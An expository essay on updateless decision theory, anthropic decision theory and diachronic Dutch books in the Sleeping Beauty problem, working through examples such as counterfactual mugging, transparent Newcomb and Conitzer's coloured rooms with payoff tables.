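In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats each possible world as a program that runs the agent's decision procedure at one or more points. For each possible output, the agent works out how every program would continue if the procedure returned that output wherever it received the agent's present input. The agent then weights the results by the programs' prior probabilities and picks the output with the best total.

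A bet pays Beauty $30 on heads and costs her $10 at each awakening on tails. On Sunday, the plan to accept it was worth $5. The heads program runs her procedure once with the input "awake, day unknown", and the tails program runs it twice with that input. Accepting is therefore still worth $5 when she wakes, so she takes the bet. She doesn't need to know which of the three possible awakenings she is in, because her procedure returns the same output in all of them.

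If the researchers tell her it is Monday, and offer the bet only then, her input is "awake, Monday". Each program contains one such point, so accepting is worth 1/2 × 30 − 1/2 × 10 = $10. The new information changes which points she has to consider, but the probability of each program is still one half.

Dai gives an example in which an agent that never updates behaves exactly as if it had updated. An urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent draws them one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red. It earns a logarithmic score, which has the highest average when the stated probability equals the true frequency. Half of all possible orders begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The probability the agent states after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, so its best choice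 is 4/9, the same probability an ordinary Bayesian would reach by updating.

The agreement depends on the output having no effect in worlds where the input doesn't occur. That condition can fail if another program always returns the same output as the agent's procedure, or the first part of that output. A predictor might run such a program to forecast the agent's choice. Dai's agent treats the other program's output as a logical consequence of its own. It estimates such consequences with what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose design Dai left as an open problem. The standard examples specify how the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's choice.

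### From single outputs to whole policies

A few months after proposing that an agent choose single outputs, Dai found a simple problem that this method couldn't solve. In it, Omega, the usual name in this literature for an honest and very accurate predictor, tells you that it has just copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

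Suppose your number is 1. To compare A with B, you need to know what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and you get nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options seem to bring $10, so you might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way, and if you both choose A, neither of you gets anything.

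The remedy is to set the input aside and compare whole policies. There are four that don't randomize:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same procedure, including its tie-breaking rule, so they choose the same policy. Each copy then looks up that policy's entry for its own number.

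The earlier version would work if the copies held suitable beliefs, but a calculation about one copy's action gives no reason to hold them. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is sure that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both beliefs come true. The opposite pair of beliefs would also come true, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either pair. If the copies had no numbers, they would have the same input, so any policy would treat them identically. Their best option would be to choose at random with even chances, which wins half the time if their random choices are independent.

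Choosing a whole policy works in this example because the two copies share a procedure and want the same thing. Dai concluded from the example that if thinking about correlations can't coordinate even two copies of one agent, it is unlikely to produce a fair agreement among agents with different procedures and aims. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) discuss both choosing policies and the problem of logical consequences as promising research directions.

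### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes the best-known case in which a policy matters for a world the agent isn't in. Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You knew nothing about this before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

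There is only one input to which you must respond, so a policy is either to pay when asked or to refuse. By the prior, their values are:

- paying: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950
- refusing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = $0

A UDT agent therefore pays. An EDT agent first updates on the coin having landed tails, so it assigns heads zero probability. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports. The main dispute between UDT's supporters and critics is whether accepting a known loss can be rational.

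Omega only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip, because the prize is so large compared with the payment. If it forecasts either policy correctly with probability r, paying is worth −50 + 5,000r and refusing is worth 5,000 × (1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

An EDT agent that heard about the deal before the toss would want to pay. Nesov imagines it signing a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request. After tails, it would then lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so it would pay. The encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency. An agent that follows EDT or CDT wants its later self to do something that its later self won't want to do, so it has a reason to rewrite its own decision procedure if it can. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when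 agents would keep their own properties over time, and sketches some positive results for several versions of UDT.

Commitment can't be the whole argument for paying, though. The decision theorist Benya Fallenstein imagined that Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so no human has ever been able to gain by committing to pay. Fallenstein at first concluded that one should refuse in this version, but later thought that one should pay. A UDT agent's prior comes before all its observations, even lifelong ones, so the blue sky doesn't change its calculation.

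Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega depends on what its prior contains. A commenter on Nesov's problem invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the prior probability of being in No-mega's world and 1 − p is the probability of being in Omega's, then with Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

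A UDT agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega has turned up and No-mega hasn't, because that would be updating. It has to argue either that No-mega was improbable from the start, or that other imaginary beings who reward the opposite policy are just as probable and cancel No-mega out. Both arguments are reasonable for a being invented as an objection to the theory. They also show how much the theory depends on the prior, because no later observation can correct it.

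Whether an updateless agent pays also depends on what it cares about. In the comments on Fallenstein's formal version of UDT, one reader pointed out that an agent with no concern for worlds it doesn't inhabit would refuse to pay, even by the prior. A little concern can be enough to change this. If the agent cares about money in the heads world w times as much as money in the tails world, paying is better when w × $10,000 is more than $100, so the break-even point is w = 0.01. If the prize were only $101, w would have to be above 0.99. Fallenstein replied that a decision theory takes an agent's values as given and shouldn't rule any of them out. Dai was less sure that this settles the matter. Two copies of a selfish person would each care more about themselves, but two copies of a UDT agent would agree on how much each copy matters. Dai suspected that our reluctance to pay Omega comes from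 the same kind of selfishness, and that we can't be confident that paying is right until we know whether such selfishness is a mistake.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent takes both whatever it sees, while a UDT agent takes only the large box when it sees the million inside. To work out UDT's full policy, we need to state the predictor's rule more exactly. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains why "fill the box if the agent will take only that box" is inadequate. Some agents would take both boxes if the large one were full and only the large one if it were empty. The predictor would be wrong about such an agent whether or not it filled the box.

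The usual rule is that the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the thousand behind. Suppose this forecast is right 95% of the time. An agent can then have any of four policies, apart from random ones:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take only the large box | take only the large box | $950,000 |
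| take only the large box | take both | $950,050 |
| take both | take only the large box | $50,050 |
| take both | take both | $51,000 |

The best policy is to leave the thousand if the million is there and take the thousand if the million is missing. The forecast doesn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the thousand in that case. If the predictor instead filled the box for agents who would leave the thousand on seeing an *empty* box, the best policy would be to take both boxes when the large one is full and leave with nothing when it is empty. That policy is worth 0.95 × $1,001,000, or $950,950.

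An EDT agent follows the last policy in the table because it can already see the contents, so its action gives it no further evidence about them. Arbital adds that the predictor must have some chance of error. With a perfect predictor, seeing a full box and taking both has probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on it is undefined.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of a theory closely related to UDT, defends taking both boxes. An agent who can see the money is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both. The critic grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars and that most who take both get $1,000, but denies that this makes taking one box rational. The two sides agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether a choice is rational because it comes from a policy that does well or because it is the best thing to do in the agent's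 situation.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that an EDT agent could get the million by committing in advance only if it understood the whole arrangement and had a chance to bind itself before seeing what is in the boxes. A UDT agent doesn't need to commit in advance, because it evaluates its policy by the prior even if it first hears of the problem when the million is already in front of it.

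### Fallenstein's simplified version

Dai's formulation leaves a good deal open, such as how to search programs and what the mathematical intuition does. Fallenstein, in *SUDT: a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, removes these complications to get a model that one can apply by hand. A decision problem consists of possible worlds w with prior probabilities P(w), the situations in which the agent might have to act, and the actions available in each. A function o(w, π) gives the outcome of following policy π in world w, and u gives the utility of that outcome. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

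EU(π) = Σ P(w) · u(o(w, π))

In this formula, the probabilities of the worlds don't depend on the policy, so a policy can make a difference only through the outcomes. And o depends on the whole policy, including the actions it assigns to situations that never arise in w. In the mugging, Omega asks for nothing in the heads world, but the outcome there still depends on what the agent would do if asked. The model can also handle a coin that Omega tosses only after the agent has acted, if each world specifies in advance how every such coin would land.

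Fallenstein applies the model to a problem with a million copies of one agent. Omega tosses a coin that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing heads. On heads it puts all the copies in identical green rooms. On tails it puts one in a green room and the others in red rooms. It then asks the copies in green rooms to say "heads" or "tails". If they name the side that came up, humanity has a splendid future, and if they don't, Omega destroys the world. A policy of saying "heads" in a green room saves the world with probability 0.001, and one of saying "tails" saves it with probability 0.999, so an agent following UDT says "tails".

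Under SIA, a copy that finds itself in a green room multiplies the prior for heads by a million and the prior for tails by one. The weights are then 1,000 for heads (0.001 × 1,000,000) and 0.999 for tails, so the copy becomes about 99.9% confident of heads. Widest-class SSA gives the same ratio if the copies are the only observers. An EDT agent using either rule therefore says "heads", as do all its copies, and the world survives one time in a thousand. With minimal-class SSA, the agent stays 0.1% confident of heads and says "tails".

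The mistake resembles double counting, though here the payoff doesn't grow with the number of copies. The copies in green rooms jointly bring about a single result, so their number shouldn't affect the calculation, but the update includes it. A reader of Fallenstein's essay objected that a copy should claim only its share of responsibility for a joint decision. If the agent divides each weight by the number of copies who decide, it exactly undoes the update, turning 1,000 back into 0.001 and leaving 0.999 unchanged.

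The example doesn't need copies. Omega could instead gather a million different people who all reason alike, then ask every one of them on heads and one chosen at random on tails. The world is saved if everyone asked gives the answer that matches the coin. Each person knows who she is, so being asked is ordinary evidence for her. It is a million times as probable on heads as on tails, which makes her about 99.9% confident of heads. If she expects the others to choose as she does, she says "heads", with the same bad result. This suggests that the rules for self-locating belief are not solely to blame.

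### When the choice affects whether the agent is there

In the mugging and the green room, the agent's choice did not affect whether it would face the decision. Fallenstein thinks the strongest case against updating comes from problems where the choice does affect this.

In a milder version of Fallenstein's example, Omega wakes you in 2100 after decades of suspended animation and hands you a button. Pressing it lowers your utility by one unit and does nothing else. Omega explains that you have the button because either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press it, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise, you would have woken up without a button. Suppose that flourishing and extinction were equally probable, that humanity's flourishing is worth 1,000,000 units of utility to you, and that Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time.

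If you would press, you nearly always get the button in worlds where humanity has flourished. If you wouldn't, you nearly always get it in worlds where humanity has died out. An EDT agent holding the button therefore calculates:

- pressing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1 = 989,999
- not pressing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

It presses the button, apparently to save humanity. But according to the prior, humanity flourishes with probability 1/2 under either policy. An agent with a policy of pressing gets the button half the time, so that policy is worth 500,000 − 0.5. A policy of not pressing is worth 500,000, so a UDT agent doesn't press.

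Pressing and flourishing are uncorrelated before Omega decides who gets a button, and they become correlated among people who have one only because of how Omega selects them. An agent that conditions on having a button introduces this correlation into its beliefs and then acts on it.

One reader thought that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem ought to press the button. Another answered by asking what you would commit to before the story began. Committing to take one box leads the predictor to put a million dollars in that box, but committing to press the button doesn't affect whether humanity survives. It only changes the circumstances in which Omega would hand you the button. This seems the right way to separate the two cases, at least if you already accept that the view from the prior matters. An EDT agent can fairly object that it is no longer choosing from the prior.

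Fallenstein considered two other forms of updating. The first keeps the prior probabilities but treats the agent as indifferent to every world in which it doesn't face the decision, giving all such worlds a utility of zero. This agent still presses the button. In problems where it can decide whether it will exist, its choice also depends on whether the world would have a utility above or below zero. Adding the same constant to every utility can therefore change what the agent does, which should never happen. The second form rules out a world only if no policy would have brought the agent to its present situation there. That gives the right answer about the button, but Fallenstein found it ad hoc, since the worlds ruled out would depend on which actions happened to be listed as options. Fallenstein concluded that one should give up on updating in problems of this kind. Defenders of EDT might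 instead look for a better account of what the agent's own action reveals.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong reaches much the same method from the Sleeping Beauty problem, and describes his anthropic decision theory as UDT applied to questions about self-location. He uses only what every observer can agree on, including an outsider's probability for the coin flip, Beauty's utility function, and the fact that her copies are identical. He assigns no probabilities to being one copy or another.

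His prices for the coupon that pays £1 on tails follow from two short sums. If Beauty cares about the total welfare of all her awakenings, then on Sunday a policy of buying at £x each time is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive if x is below 2/3. If she cares about the average welfare per awakening, the two purchases on tails count as one, and the policy is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

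which is positive if x is below 1/2. A Beauty who values the total bets as if she had updated by SIA and counted one awakening, and a Beauty who values the average bets as a halfer would. Neither has changed her probability for the coin.

Armstrong connects Sunday's plan to what Beauty does on waking by assuming that an agent can commit its later selves to a plan, unless they forget it or have different preferences. In some versions there is no Sunday, because a machine creates one or two people after the coin toss. For these he adds the principle that problems with the same agents, choices, probabilities and consequences should be decided the same way, whatever their history. He supports it by imagining that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and that somebody offers to sell her those memories back for just long enough to make her decision. It seems that she shouldn't pay,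 since the memories contain nothing relevant to the decision.

The average becomes more complicated if Beauty includes other people in it. With k others, buying raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + k) on tails and lowers it by x/(1 + k) on heads. She breaks even at

x = (2 + 2k) / (4 + 3k)

This is 50p with nobody else, about 57p with one other person, and about 66p with a hundred. As percentages, these are also the probabilities of tails that widest-class SSA gives when there are k extra observers in each world. Instead of deciding who belongs in the reference class, we now have to decide whose welfare goes into the average, which may be no easier but is a familiar question in ethics.

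Selfish copies are harder to analyze because it isn't obvious what their self-interest includes. Suppose the two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each has a 1/4 overall probability of being that one. If it lands tails, both exist. On a physical view of identity, Beauty cares only about herself, so she doesn't care what happens in a heads world containing only Snow White. On a psychological view, she cares about whichever of them exists on heads, since that person is just like her, but on tails she cares only about herself.

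| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price she accepts | | 67p | 50p |

The last row follows from multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding. Armstrong justifies using these sums with the further principle that agents should make the same decision in any two problems with the same set-up, possible joint decisions and utilities. A causal theorist can object that the principle already treats the copies' decisions as connected. Armstrong replies that even a causal theorist would want other agents, including her own future copies, to follow it. That explains why a selfish agent would like everyone to adopt the principle, but it doesn't show that a single selfish copy has a reason to adopt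 it.

All this assumes exact copies. For agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will both decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "we will decide in opposite ways" is not, because they will still do the same thing if they both believe it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the outsider's probabilities.

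For example, suppose both Beauties want to maximise the total money for a shared cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value the coupon at 5p extra. They can safely assume they will choose alike if the price is below 67p or above 72p, because the extra 5p doesn't change the decision at those prices. Between the two prices they might choose differently, so they can't rely on the assumption. There can also be several self-confirming linkings that favour different agents, and Armstrong has no general way to choose among them. He therefore doesn't present the extended theory as ideal, and says it would need an agreed method of dividing the gains.

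Armstrong uses the theory to explain two older puzzles about observers. One is the presumptuous philosopher, who is certain that the universe is large because a large universe contains more people like him. Suppose the large universe would contain a trillion trillion such philosophers and the small universe only one. If the philosopher wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, he should bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, since that many philosophers will win if he is right. If he is psychologically selfish, Armstrong says he should bet at even odds. A physically selfish philosopher would also accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, by the same reasoning as in the table.

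The Doomsday Argument becomes a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives for a long time, and the other pays £1 if some unrelated event occurs. Suppose each event has a probability of 1/2, and there will be a trillion people in all if humanity survives and 100 billion if it doesn't. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the coupon on the unrelated event, because it might pay out in the smaller population, where a pound raises the average by ten times as much. That coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to her as the one on survival. She bets as if she expected doom, though she gives survival the same probability as everyone else. Someone who cares about total welfare values each coupon at 50p.

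## Bets that guarantee a loss across awakenings

In a diachronic Dutch book, a bookmaker offers bets at different times, such as some on Sunday and others when Beauty wakes. An agent who accepts them all is sure to lose money, which she could have avoided by refusing them all. Philosophers usually take this to show that her judgments at one time conflict with her judgments at another. They have built diachronic Dutch books against nearly every combination of a decision theory and a view about Sleeping Beauty's coin.

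### What makes a book fair

The simplest book catches halfers who use widest-class SSA. They give heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and 2/3 once they learn that it is Monday. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, used a book of this kind to argue for one third, and the essay *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* gives a version with these stakes:

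| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$14 | +$16 |
| Monday bet, after Beauty learns the day | +$11 | −$19 |
| Total | −$3 | −$3 |

The halfer values the Sunday bet at 1/2 × (−14) + 1/2 × 16 = $1 and the Monday bet at 2/3 × 11 − 1/3 × 19 = $1, so she accepts both. EDT doesn't protect her, because she knows she will face the Monday bet only once.

Thirders also seem vulnerable to a guaranteed loss. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano cites a result of Paul Teller and David Lewis that an agent can avoid diachronic Dutch books only by planning to update by conditionalization. A thirder seems to break this rule when her probability for heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern tried to build a Dutch book from this change. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she is offered a bet that loses $20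 on heads and wins $10 on tails. A thirder who considers only the bet in front of her values the Monday bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she would take it for a few extra cents. She would then lose about $5 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

If the bookmaker also offers the second bet on Tuesday, Beauty wins it twice on tails and finishes $5 ahead. If he offers it only on Monday and she knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. She then gives heads a probability of 1/2 and refuses, since the bet is worth −$5. The Dutch book works only if she wrongly expects a second offer. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, therefore requires that the agent be willing to take the bets when she knows the bookmaker's whole plan. Without this requirement, a bookmaker could exploit anyone by selling bets on rain only before dry days and bets on dry weather only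 before rainy days.

### Hitchcock's book against halfers

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, meets the requirement by putting the bookmaker to sleep too. The bookmaker wakes whenever Beauty does, with the same gaps in his memory, so he never knows more than she does and has to offer her the same bet every time.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Bet at each awakening | +$10 | −$10 |
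| Total if she accepts every bet | −$5 | −$5 |

On tails Beauty makes the waking bet twice, and the $20 she loses outweighs the $15 she wins on the Sunday bet. A halfer seems bound to accept each bet, because it offers even odds, she considers heads and tails equally likely, and a sweetener makes it slightly favourable.

However, she accepts the waking bet only if she reasons causally. A causal halfer knows that her present choice has no effect on the other day. What she does on that day adds the same amount to the value of accepting and of refusing, so she values accepting at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = $0 plus the sweetener. An evidential halfer expects to choose the same way both times if the coin landed tails, so she counts the tails loss twice, calculates 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −$5, and refuses. Frank Arntzenius noticed this before Hitchcock published the set of bets, and Briggs works through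 both calculations.

A causal halfer can be led into a sure loss without a Sunday bet. *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* describes a set of bets, all made after waking, that does this to causal halfers who stay at one half when they learn that it is Monday. At each awakening, Beauty is offered a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she is also offered a bet that loses $11 on heads and wins $15 on tails. She values these bets at $1 and $2. If she accepts every bet, she makes the first one twice on tails, so she loses $1 on either heads (10 − 11) or tails (15 − 16). An evidential halfer counts the tails loss at both awakenings, values the first bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 16 = −$3, and turns it down.

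A causal halfer can admit that she will lose the money and deny that this makes her irrational. The 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends this answer with slightly different stakes. At each awakening Beauty can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. From a halfer's point of view, her expected total winnings depend on both choices as follows:

| | She buys on the other day too | She refuses on the other day |
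|---|---|---|
| She buys now | −$10 | +$10 |
| She refuses now | −$20 | $0 |

Buying is $10 better in either column, but always buying is worse than never buying, so Beauty faces a Prisoner's Dilemma against herself. Adding a Sunday bet that costs $65 and pays $140 on tails turns the expected loss from always buying into a certain loss of $5. The post's author accepts that Beauty will lose the $5, but argues that refusing once would be worse. If she is going to buy on the other day anyway, refusing now would leave her with an expected loss of $15.

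A reader objected that the two players in this dilemma are the same person and share a bank account. The author replied that the table already accounts for this, since every entry is Beauty's total, and that a causal agent still cannot change both choices at once. The reply is consistent, but it justifies accepting the loss only for someone who already assigns a credence of one half. A causal thirder values the ticket at 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 40 = −$6.67, and so never buys it.

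### Briggs's book against evidential thirders

Briggs constructed bets that guarantee Beauty a loss under the opposite combination, in which she gives heads a probability of one third and counts both of her choices.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Bet at each awakening | −$20 | +$5 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$5 | −$5 |

On Sunday the first bet is fair. When she wakes, she reasons that if the coin landed tails she will accept on both days and win $10 in total, so accepting is worth 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0. The bookmaker can make both bets attractive by adding 60 cents to the heads outcome and 30 cents to the tails outcome of the Sunday bet, and 30 cents to each outcome of the bet at each awakening. The Sunday bet is then worth 45 cents to her and the waking bet 50 cents. She accepts both and loses $4.10 whichever way the coin landed.

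An evidential halfer would refuse the waking bet because she values it at 1/2 × (−20) + 1/2 × 10 = −$5. A causal thirder would also refuse it, valuing it at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 5 = −$3.33. Only the evidential thirder, who double counts the second awakening, thinks a chance of winning $5 twice makes up for the risk of losing $20.

### Briggs's pairing

Briggs concludes that evidential decision theorists should be halfers and causal decision theorists should be thirders. Both combinations avoid both books, and a little algebra shows that no fair book with one Sunday bet and one bet repeated at every awakening can catch them. Let the Sunday bet pay s_H on heads and s_T on tails, and let the waking bet pay w_H and w_T each time. Everyone accepts the Sunday bet if s_H + s_T > 0. They accept the waking bet under these conditions:

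| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | w_H + w_T > 0 | w_H + 2w_T > 0 |
| EDT | w_H + 2w_T > 0 | w_H + 4w_T > 0 |

For the two combinations that share a condition, adding it to the Sunday condition gives

(s_H + w_H) + (s_T + 2w_T) > 0

The first bracket is Beauty's total on heads and the second is her total on tails. If their sum is positive, they cannot both be negative, so she avoids a sure loss. Hitchcock's waking bet, with w_H = 10 and w_T = −10, satisfies the causal halfer's condition once sweetened, but w_H + 2w_T is 10 − 20, which is well below zero. Briggs's bet likewise satisfies the evidential thirder's condition while making the sum negative.

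Briggs proves immunity to a guaranteed loss for any number of worlds and awakenings, assuming that the agent bets the same way whenever her evidence is the same, that accepting a bet tells her nothing about its outcome, and that a bet affects her only through its payoff. The halfers in the proof use minimal-class SSA. Draper and Pust's Dutch book still guarantees a loss for widest-class halfers, whichever decision theory they follow.

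Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, uses the two books to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be one half. Briggs's book rules out evidential thirding, and Zhang thinks causal reasoning doesn't suit Sleeping Beauty because on Monday her choice for Tuesday still lies ahead, whereas the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem are already fixed. A causal halfer who foresees Hitchcock's book also has reason to withdraw from the experiment. If the researchers woke Beauty a hundred times on tails, a causal halfer would lose $1,000 on the waking bets, while an evidential halfer would refuse them all.

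The last two of these points count only against causal halfers, because a causal thirder refuses Hitchcock's bet however often she wakes. The point about timing is also weak. Because Beauty's memory is erased, what she does on Monday affects her choice on Tuesday no more than what she does on Tuesday affects her choice on Monday. So the two Dutch books still don't rule out either of Briggs's pairs.

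Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT, using a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. Together with Hitchcock's book against halfers who follow CDT, it would be an argument against CDT whether one is a halfer or a thirder. Korzukhin's diagnosis is that CDT lets the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence her choice. *Simple Dutch books versus Sleeping Beauty halfers* replies that the awakenings in Korzukhin's case need to coordinate, because the payoff isn't simply a sum of separate bets. A causal thirder who thinks the decision through may settle on accepting or on refusing. She can lose, but her theory doesn't force her to, whereas Hitchcock's book forces a causal halfer to lose.

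### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same evidence every time she wakes. Conitzer found that if the awakenings differ in a detail irrelevant to the bet, evidential halfers also lose.

In Conitzer's variant, the researchers always wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's. She gets no offer in a grey room. The table shows the four equally probable worlds and her net winnings in each.

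| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the Sunday bet, which has an expected value of 1/2 × 22 − 1/2 × 20 = 1. Suppose that Beauty then wakes in a white room. This rules out "black, then grey", and each of the other three worlds contains one white awakening out of two. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that each of these worlds has probability 1/3, and that the second coin landed on "opposite" with probability 2/3.

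If it does, Beauty also wakes in a black room on the other day. An evidential agent who takes her present choice as evidence of what she does there expects to win 9 twice:

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She accepts, as she would in a black room by the same reasoning, and loses 2 in every world. A causal agent calculates an expected value of 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses.

Conitzer traces the evidential agent's mistake to a biased selection of worlds. From inside a white room, she counts what she would win by accepting in a black room. But she has ruled out "black, then grey", the only world where accepting in a black room loses her money. In the original problem, a halfer's probabilities make up for counting both choices. Here, only one awakening in each remaining world has her present evidence, so her probabilities are the same as a thirder's and can't make up for it.

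The argument assumes that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. An evidential agent could instead treat her choice as evidence only about awakenings with exactly the same evidence. She would then refuse the bet, as the causal agent does. Conitzer considers this unreasonable, since the two rooms and the bets in them are perfectly symmetric. Her view would make sense if a brain scan showed that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms. But a scan could just as well show that the colour has no influence on her decisions, and one such case is enough for the Dutch book to work.

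The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Let d be how much more probable Beauty thinks it is that she accepts in a black room if she accepts in the white one than if she refuses. Accepting is then better than refusing by

2/3 × 9 × (1 + d) − 1/3 × 24 = 6d − 2

so with Conitzer's stakes she accepts if d is above one third. Other stakes work for weaker correlations. If the waking bet loses 19 on grey instead of 24, a d of 0.1 is enough, and the bookmaker can still guarantee a profit by offering her 18.60 on grey against 18.40 on "opposite" on Sunday.

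A small change to ordinary Sleeping Beauty produces the same result. In the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", a friend shows Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, in an order decided by a separate coin toss or die roll. If she sees red, she can rule out one of four equally probable combinations, the one where the coin landed heads and Monday's paper is blue. Minimal-class SSA then gives heads a probability of 1/3. An evidential halfer who expects to choose alike on red and blue days now values Briggs's waking bet as an evidential thirder does, and accepts it. Zhang, who defends the evidential halfer, agrees that heads has a probability of 1/3 given a red paper and denies only that this bears on the original problem. Real awakenings always differ in some such detail, like a noise in the corridor or an itch, so this halfer avoids the guaranteed loss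 only if the experiment is unusually controlled or she denies that her choices match.

Some halfers resist the move to 1/3 by treating the present awakening as a random draw from all of Beauty's awakenings. This keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 when she sees a red paper. In the rooms example, however, she always wakes twice, so this approach gives the same three probabilities of 1/3 as before. Conitzer chose the example partly for this reason.

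Irrelevant details can hurt a minimal-class halfer even if she reasons causally. In Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015), researchers toss two fair coins, then wake Beauty on Monday to show her one coin and on Tuesday to show her the other. She can't tell the coins apart. If she sees heads, the remaining worlds are heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads. Minimal-class SSA gives each a third, so her probability that the coins match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same happens if she sees tails, so she knows on Sunday that her probability will fall.

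A bookmaker can exploit this with two kinds of bet. On Sunday, he offers her a bet that wins $29 if the coins match and loses $27 if they differ. At each awakening, he offers one that loses $18 if they match and wins $10 if they differ. The causal halfer values the waking bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 18, or about 67 cents. An evidential halfer who expects to make the same choice whichever face she sees values it at twice that. Both halfers accept every bet. Because they make the waking bet twice, they lose $7 whether the coins match (29 − 36) or differ (−27 + 20). Thirders refuse the waking bet because they keep the probability of a match at 1/2, since the heads-heads world contains two awakenings where she sees heads.

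### One policy chosen on Sunday

Suppose Beauty instead chooses her whole policy on Sunday, using her prior probabilities. The table shows what each bet, without sweeteners, is then worth to her over the whole experiment.

| Book | Who accepts every bet | Bet that the policy refuses | Value of that bet on Sunday | Value of the other bet on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and Pust's kind | Widest-class halfers | Monday bet | −$4 | +$1 |
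| Hitchcock's | Causal halfers | Waking bet | −$5 | $0 |
| The book without a Sunday bet | Causal minimal-class halfers | Bet at each awakening | −$3 | +$2 |
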